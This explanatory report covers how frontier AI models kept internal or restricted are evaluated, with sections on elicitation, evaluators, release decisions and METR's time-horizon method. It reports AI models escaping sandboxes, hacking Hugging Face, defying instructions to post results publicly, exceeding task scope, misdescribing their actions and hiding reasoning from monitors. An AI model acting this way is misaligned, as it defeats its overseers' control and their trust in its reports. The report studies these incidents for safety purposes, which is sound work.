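# Testing the capabilities of frontier AI models that are not widely released

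## Which frontier models are not widely released, and how are they tested?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and most people use them through a chat app or other software that sends requests to the company's servers. A company often has a stronger model than the ones it sells. Its staff may have been using a newer model for weeks, and a few outside organisations may have a version that nobody else can get. Even a model that anyone can buy may do its best work only at a price few customers would pay. To find out what these models can do, developers and outside evaluators run capability evaluations, in which a model attempts tasks and a person or a program scores the results.

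### Four ways a model can be out of reach

An internal model is one that only its developer's staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. OpenAI paused their access after the model got around restrictions, and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

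A restricted model goes to selected outside organisations but not to the public. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon this way on 30 September 2026, giving it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government, for fear that hackers would misuse it. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers. This access was for paying users. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* lists developers who pay by use and subscribers to two Google plans, the cheaper at $20 a month. A separate version with specialised cybersecurity abilities still goes only to vetted defenders through the Fairwind Program, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

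Developers also test unfinished models. They can test a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training, and the result can change the rest of the training. On 7 August 2026, while still developing its Astra model, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the stricter isolation and monitoring that followed. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by the start of October.

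Released models can also be run at budgets that hardly anyone has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, is open to all users. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* recounts that one of the company's engineers set it to design a prototype operating system, and that more than 1,000 agents, each an instance of the model with its own share of the work, wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), so each billion output tokens on such a job would cost a customer $40,000.

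The same model often moves through several of these categories. Google was already using Argon for quantum computing research and for moving its own code between systems when it announced the model, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, so Argon went from internal to restricted to generally available within a few weeks in autumn. One model can also have two statuses at once. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and most organisations that want Mythos have to apply for it. When Fable's filters catch a request, such as one for code that exploits a software flaw, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. A member of the public testing Fable's hacking ability would therefore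 be testing Opus 4.8 for part of the time, and might not notice.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, describes evaluations as “structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain”. The guide mainly covers dangerous domains: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own. The same method works for mathematics or ordinary programming. Evaluators test what the model can do when it tries, not whether it would choose to do it or whether anything would stop it.

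Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 show that a model's capability may not predict its behaviour. To test capability, Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already found and published the model could find. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. To test behaviour, Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model should not leave. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and of the five Claude models compared, it was also the least likely to break out.

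Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model work, for instance whether a cleverly worded request gets past Fable's filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes them from capability tests by when they are run and what methods evaluators use. In capability tests, evaluators look for the upper limit of a capability before the developer adds guardrails, and they may use everything a particular kind of attacker could use, including further training of the model. They test safeguards after the guardrails are added, mainly by varying the prompts, and again whenever the developer changes the model or gives it a new tool. The taxonomy also includes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. One group attempts the task with the model's help and another with only a web search,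 and the difference between their results is the model's contribution.

A single run can produce evidence on both capability and behaviour. OpenAI tried its long-running internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, and other contestants went on to build on the improvement. OpenAI had told the model to post its findings only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI attributes this to their being less persistent and failing to find a hole, so their better record on behaviour was partly due to a lack of capability.

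Behaviour is also harder to study in a model with few users. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that search for violations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. For an internal model, the only real use to observe is by staff.

### One task from prompt to score

In a hypothetical capability test, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair software. The evaluator prepares a folder with a short program that counts the days between two dates but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. In a two-sentence prompt, the text that opens the task, the evaluator tells the model that some answers are wrong and asks it to find and fix the fault.

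Before the model processes the prompt, software splits the text into tokens, perhaps 30 of them here. Everything the model reads and writes during the test adds to the count. The model can only produce tokens, so to open a folder it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command to list the files, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. After fifteen turns, the model has read the code, tried a few dates, changed one line and reported the task as finished. A grading program then runs the repaired code on fifty pairs of dates that the model has not seen. The attempt scores 1 if all fifty answers are right and 0 otherwise. Because the model can take a different approach each time, the evaluator runs the task ten times. Seven attempts pass, so the score is 70%.

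Each attempt used about 20,000 tokens. Tokens are the usual measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the far larger amount used to train it. Evaluators normally set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. Test-time compute varies enormously between tasks. The leap-year fix would cost less than a dollar at Fable 5.2's prices. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an internal model roughly 4,000 mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

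The evaluator reads the records of the three failed attempts. In two of them, the model ran out of tokens halfway through a sensible repair. In the third, the scaffold cut off the end of a file, so the model never saw the faulty line. The evaluator doubles the token budget, fixes the truncation and tests the same model again, and its score rises from 70% to 90%. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation.

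The higher figure is the better estimate of what the model can do, since both causes of failure were faults in the test. The Frontier Model Forum asks evaluators to distinguish such easily fixed problems from limits that would also hinder a determined user. A model with safety training may also score zero because it refuses to attack a computer, and the score doesn't distinguish this from not knowing how, so developers keep versions that refuse less often purely for testing. Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure, because a model that passes without cheating can do the task, but one that fails might have passed with more tokens or a better scaffold.

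### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets different protections for each. Other developers take roughly the same approach.

Developers start testing a model during training. They run quick automated tests on checkpoints and look for jumps, for example in scores on standard question sets or in how well the model predicts the next token in scientific text. A low score early on means little, because the model has not yet had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its guide in April 2025, judging a finished model by a nearby checkpoint was also unreliable, and the Forum advised developers to make conservative assumptions about how much the model might change in between. A large jump in a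 risky area is a reason to test more thoroughly at once, and perhaps to tighten security for the rest of training.

Next, staff use the model internally, for weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal use also provides evidence about the model. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that its existing tests had not revealed, and it turned those failures into new tests.

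The developer runs its main tests alongside this. How long they take depends on how close the model seems to a dangerous level of ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing the model with earlier ones on automated tests takes days. If the model comes near a threshold, evaluators check whether it has the skills that experts think attackers now need but lack, such as practical laboratory technique. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. Simulating a whole attack, with novices working through the steps with and without the model, gives the most direct evidence but costs too much to repeat for every model.

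Outside evaluators usually examine a model when it is nearly finished. The developer then writes a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards, and decides what to do with the model. It may release the model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, or only to approved organisations, as with Mythos 5.2. It may also hold the model back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage, as Reuters reported in September 2026.

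In practice, developers rarely follow this order. They sometimes give a model to trusted partners while their own tests are still running, and Google planned to use feedback from Argon's first testers before releasing it widely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* accordingly provides for detecting dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves because they have the checkpoints, the versions that refuse fewer requests and the computing power before anyone else does. Most separate the people who test a model from the people who build it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some also give the final decision to a third group, so that the testers are not responsible for meeting the launch date.

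The two most important outside testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and tests models under agreements with their developers.

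The private evaluators specialise in different kinds of tests. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take a person. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people in charge of it. Irregular, a security company, builds and runs hacking tests for developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains difficult benchmarks, including the FrontierMath problems, and uses them to compare models from different companies. Several evaluators may examine the same model. For example, AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

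Apollo Research and METR do more than test capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that both would work inside the company, along with Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments. Apollo Research will study selected models, some unreleased, to judge whether they could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

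## Why test a model that few people will use?

Most product tests protect the customer. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards because buyers and their families bear most of the risk. By that reasoning, a model used only by its developer's staff needs little testing until the company wants to sell it.

### Harm without release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Thieves could copy its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and run it without safeguards. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model itself, acting as an agent with access to company systems, might cause harm by pursuing goals that nobody gave it, perhaps even during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release,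 because a company can switch off public or internal access, but somebody can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

Capability tests show how much damage someone could do with a stolen model, and so how well the company needs to guard the weights. METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Testing does not itself prevent theft. The essay bases its concern about theft on the motive to steal models and cites no case of a stolen one.

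Accidents are easier to document. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from sandboxes. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the models in the American cases were either unreleased or running with their safeguards lowered for testing. These accidents happened during tests, so they are also an argument against careless testing. But a developer that knows early how well a model can break out has a reason to build a stronger sandbox.

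Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before its own staff could use it widely. Early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, and the company wanted some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. The model's system card describes a 24-hour alignment review, Anthropic's first before an internal release. Staff got the model on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the long, networked jobs that worried the company were hard to test in advance, and that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use. By then staff often gave the model more freedom and less supervision than its predecessors, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

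OpenAI now has an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. The company's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI can apply that rule only if it measures the capability before deciding whether to release the model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, gives more attention to research speed. Skilled researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. If a model can do some of their work, the company can build a better model sooner, and the better model can do more of the work. The leading company then pulls further ahead and has a reason to keep its best model away from competitors. The report describes two ways this could end badly. A model that secretly pursues its own goals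 could use its research work to gain access and resources, or a company could gather enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside noticed. The report acknowledges that little is publicly known about how companies use models internally, so both scenarios rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

Anthropic's threshold for a model's effect on research is compressing two years of progress into one, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. The model had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-assisted research. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the objectively scored tests available in early 2026. Anthropic therefore had to rely on noisy trends and staff opinions.

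### How much warning do tests give?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to reach a given ability months after the best closed models. A test of a closed model therefore gives a preview of what people will later be able to do without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay for hacking skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025.

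The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network where evaluators test whether a model can carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

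The same figures give a rough warning time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, 42 days after staff began using it on 24 February. An open-weight model that matched it four to seven months after the announcement would arrive between early August and early November. Defenders who started preparing at the announcement would have that long, while those who had known about the model's abilities since 24 February would have about five and a half to eight and a half months. Waiting for the announcement would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the available time.

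The usual delay before open-weight models catch up may not apply to a model that is out of the ordinary. AISI warns that its estimate of the delay does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, completed it in one of ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview result therefore gave less than four months' warning of an open-weight model that could complete the range at all.

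Kimi K3's average attempt was weaker, reaching step 17, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview and step 16 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was five months old, so the delay on this measure was within AISI's range. Kimi K3 was further behind on the hardest part of writing exploits, being able to run any program on the target machine. It failed to do this in all 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded on about 20.

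Estimates for general ability are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates the gap at 4.4 months, and Epoch AI at about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. For each open-weight model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured the time from the release of the first public closed model that scored as high to the release of the open model's weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, as of December 2026, most of these gaps were two to six months, including 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Open-weight models are further behind the closed models that companies keep internal, which Raschka didn't count.

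Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. A criminal gang without that hardware would have to rent it or wait for a smaller, equally capable model, which gives defenders some time against the poorest attackers.

Warning time helps only if defenders can use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the thousands of serious software flaws the model had found were still unaddressed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington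 and industry confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Better tests would help reduce that confusion.

### When a test result stops a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model “didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation” (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. It also fell short in reporting its work to users, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately.

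A capability evaluation alone would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But persistence can lead a model to overstep, as it did with OpenAI's long-running internal model. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which two, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was or whether another company would have released the model anyway.

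Capability results had delayed the release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Because the model might be rated "Critical", OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After a short delay, OpenAI released the model in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users, but kept its most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos Preview because of the results of its hacking tests. The model's system card says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for severe risks, did not require this.

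In these cases, the developer did not know before testing how many people would use the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant for ChatGPT, one of the most widely used products in the world, but it ended up with few users because of its test results. A rule exempting such models from testing would require developers to predict those results.

### Forecasts that use only public models

Governments and companies plan around forecasts of AI progress, but most forecasters only have data on public models. The longer developers hold their models back, the larger the error in these forecasts. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If the best public model has a time horizon of ten hours, an internal model six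 weeks ahead on the same trend would have one of about twelve hours, which would change few plans. A model six months ahead would have one of about 21 hours.

A steady gap between a model's development and its release makes the forecast late by a fixed amount. If the gap grows, the trend also looks too flat, so progress can seem to slow when companies are waiting longer to release models.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap will grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said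 it would depend, for instance on the company or on government intervention.

Interviewees who expected secrecy mostly pointed to competition, since a company that sells a research tool also sells it to its rivals. In ten interviews, people brought up computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to speed up its own research. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Those who didn't expect secrecy most often cited companies' need for money. A start-up founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to show investors. Some also expected the American government to step in, or secrets to leak as staff changed jobs.

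The study is better evidence for the reasons people gave than for the percentages, because Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly through personal contacts and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. In the interviews, "internal" generally meant hidden from the public, but not necessarily from the government. Events since then fit the six mixed answers best. Companies have kept selling very strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but have reserved still stronger ones for themselves.

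Companies may now have safety reasons, as well as commercial ones, for holding models back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models internal for good, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

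The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a vocal minority, but public evidence supports part of their account. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. A forecast based only on the models then on sale would have missed that version of Claude. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would further widen the gap between internal and released models.

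### Hype, cost and the case for wider use

When a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release, it also advertises the model. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator from 2019 that turned out to be harmless. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that this caution was reasonable for its time, but that OpenAI had a general worry about what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could write working attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Suspicion is still sensible because, as some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out, AI companies answer to investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate.

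Rivalry can also weaken caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

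A developer can test a model without announcing the results. METR compares dangerous capabilities to newly found software flaws, which a responsible researcher reports privately before making them public, and it accepts that secrecy about a model gives some protection. Outside tests can also show that a model is less capable than its reputation suggests, as when AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 significantly below the strongest American models. But if a developer keeps its results secret, nobody outside the company is warned. Developers can partly solve this problem by telling defenders first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. It is harder to decide how much they should then tell everyone else.

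The objection that testing takes too many resources is weaker for simple tests than for thorough ones. AISI paid about $85 in computing for each full-length run of Opus 4.6 on its cyber range, and Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview delayed internal use by a day. Experts' time is scarcer. OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent model updates and saves its specialists for occasional detailed studies. Fixing problems can take far longer than finding them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for them. Most of that time went into isolation, monitoring and other protections, so the delay is a poor argument against testing early.

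*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns that withholding models may itself be dangerous. It argues that if a model used internally to build a more capable successor has bad goals, it can pass them on, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone examines the successor for public release. A long delay before release does not prevent this, and it leaves the public and most researchers with an outdated picture of AI, gives a few people sole use of the best models, and keeps those models from outsiders who could use them for defence or safety research. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

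Wide use does reveal behaviour that tests miss. Even Anthropic's staff brought out behaviour in Mythos Preview that the company's 24-hour review had not, and millions of users would try far more. Access can also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, but a critic in the same article calls this overstated.

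The essay concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public model helps competitors, who can use it for their own research or train new models on its outputs. It calls this help to competitors plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous current models are. The essay judges that Mythos Preview posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and should have been released soon after training. Anthropic was worried about a smaller, more immediate risk, a wave of attacks on software that nobody had yet patched, and both assessments could be right.

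None of this makes testing less necessary. For models that can do most or all of AI research by themselves, the essay favors public release before companies use them in their own research. A developer that followed this advice would have to finish testing before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company.

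## How are tests made hard enough for the strongest models?

A developer learns little from testing a model before release if the test is too easy. Two models could both get full marks in a school arithmetic exam even if only one of them is capable of university mathematics. Evaluators call a test saturated when the strongest models get almost everything right. A score on a saturated test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, which may be far higher.

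Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, became too easy to distinguish the leading models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. By then the leading models were so close to that ceiling that the differences between them could be chance, and companies stopped reporting the scores.

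Newer tests have stayed hard for only months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning games that people can solve, and the best model scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale by October, scored 99.9%, although it used an adapter made for OpenAI's models that kept their reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

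A test can also be too hard. If every model fails it, the result gives only an upper bound on their capabilities. To separate strong models, a test needs some tasks within their reach and some beyond it, and evaluators must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators have looked for such tasks in long software projects, simulated company networks and unsolved research problems.

### Long tasks timed on people

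METR makes its tests harder by making the tasks longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts a ten-second choice and a ten-hour project on the same scale. A model's result is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The first version had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a few seconds, is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies to make it 30 times faster.

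METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one programmer needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours, not five. METR excludes failed attempts, which are common. In HCAST, the largest of the original task collections, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

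The next step is to test the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first use a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

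The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model has a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β). With h = 10 hours and β = 0.6, the model has a 50% chance on a ten-hour task, 65% on a five-hour one and 35% on a 20-hour one. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others in the collection, so a model gains little from being good at one kind of task, such as crosswords of different sizes.

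The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So the 80% horizon is the t at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.386, which rearranges to:

t = h · 2^(−1.386/β)

For the model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and β = 0.6, the exponent is −2.31 and 2^(−2.31) is about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about two hours. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

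The choice of success rate can change which model ranks first. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80%, Gemini's horizon is longer, at about 90 minutes compared with about 70 for Claude. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so neither lead is secure.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes the people METR times, who are new to the project. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and experienced employees may also need much less time than newcomers. When METR gave contractors some repair jobs from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. By that measure, ten hours of a newcomer's work might take someone who knows the project well between half an hour and two hours.

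### Where METR's scale runs out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 durations come from timing people, and the rest are estimates. The extra tasks still reduced the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

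The models soon caught up. METR first estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, from February, at about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the figure to eight or 20. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

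Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, which is too few to distinguish reliably between models with long horizons. Suppose each takes exactly 16 hours and β is 0.6. Under the formula, a model with a horizon of 64 hours should pass 3.8 of the five on average, and a model with a horizon of 256 hours should pass 4.6. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore changes the expected result by less than one task. Running each task more times adds limited information, because models tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

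The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the scale isn't exhausted, because METR could require 80% or 95% success and still have plenty of room left. He is right about METR's tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, well within the range those tasks cover, and the 80% horizon is the better figure for deciding how much work to hand over without checking. But AISI already uses 80% for its own hacking tasks and has still run out of room. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Stricter success rates also require better tests. At 95%, the ten-hour model's horizon would be about 20 minutes,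 and a handful of faulty tasks could change it substantially. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99% horizon.

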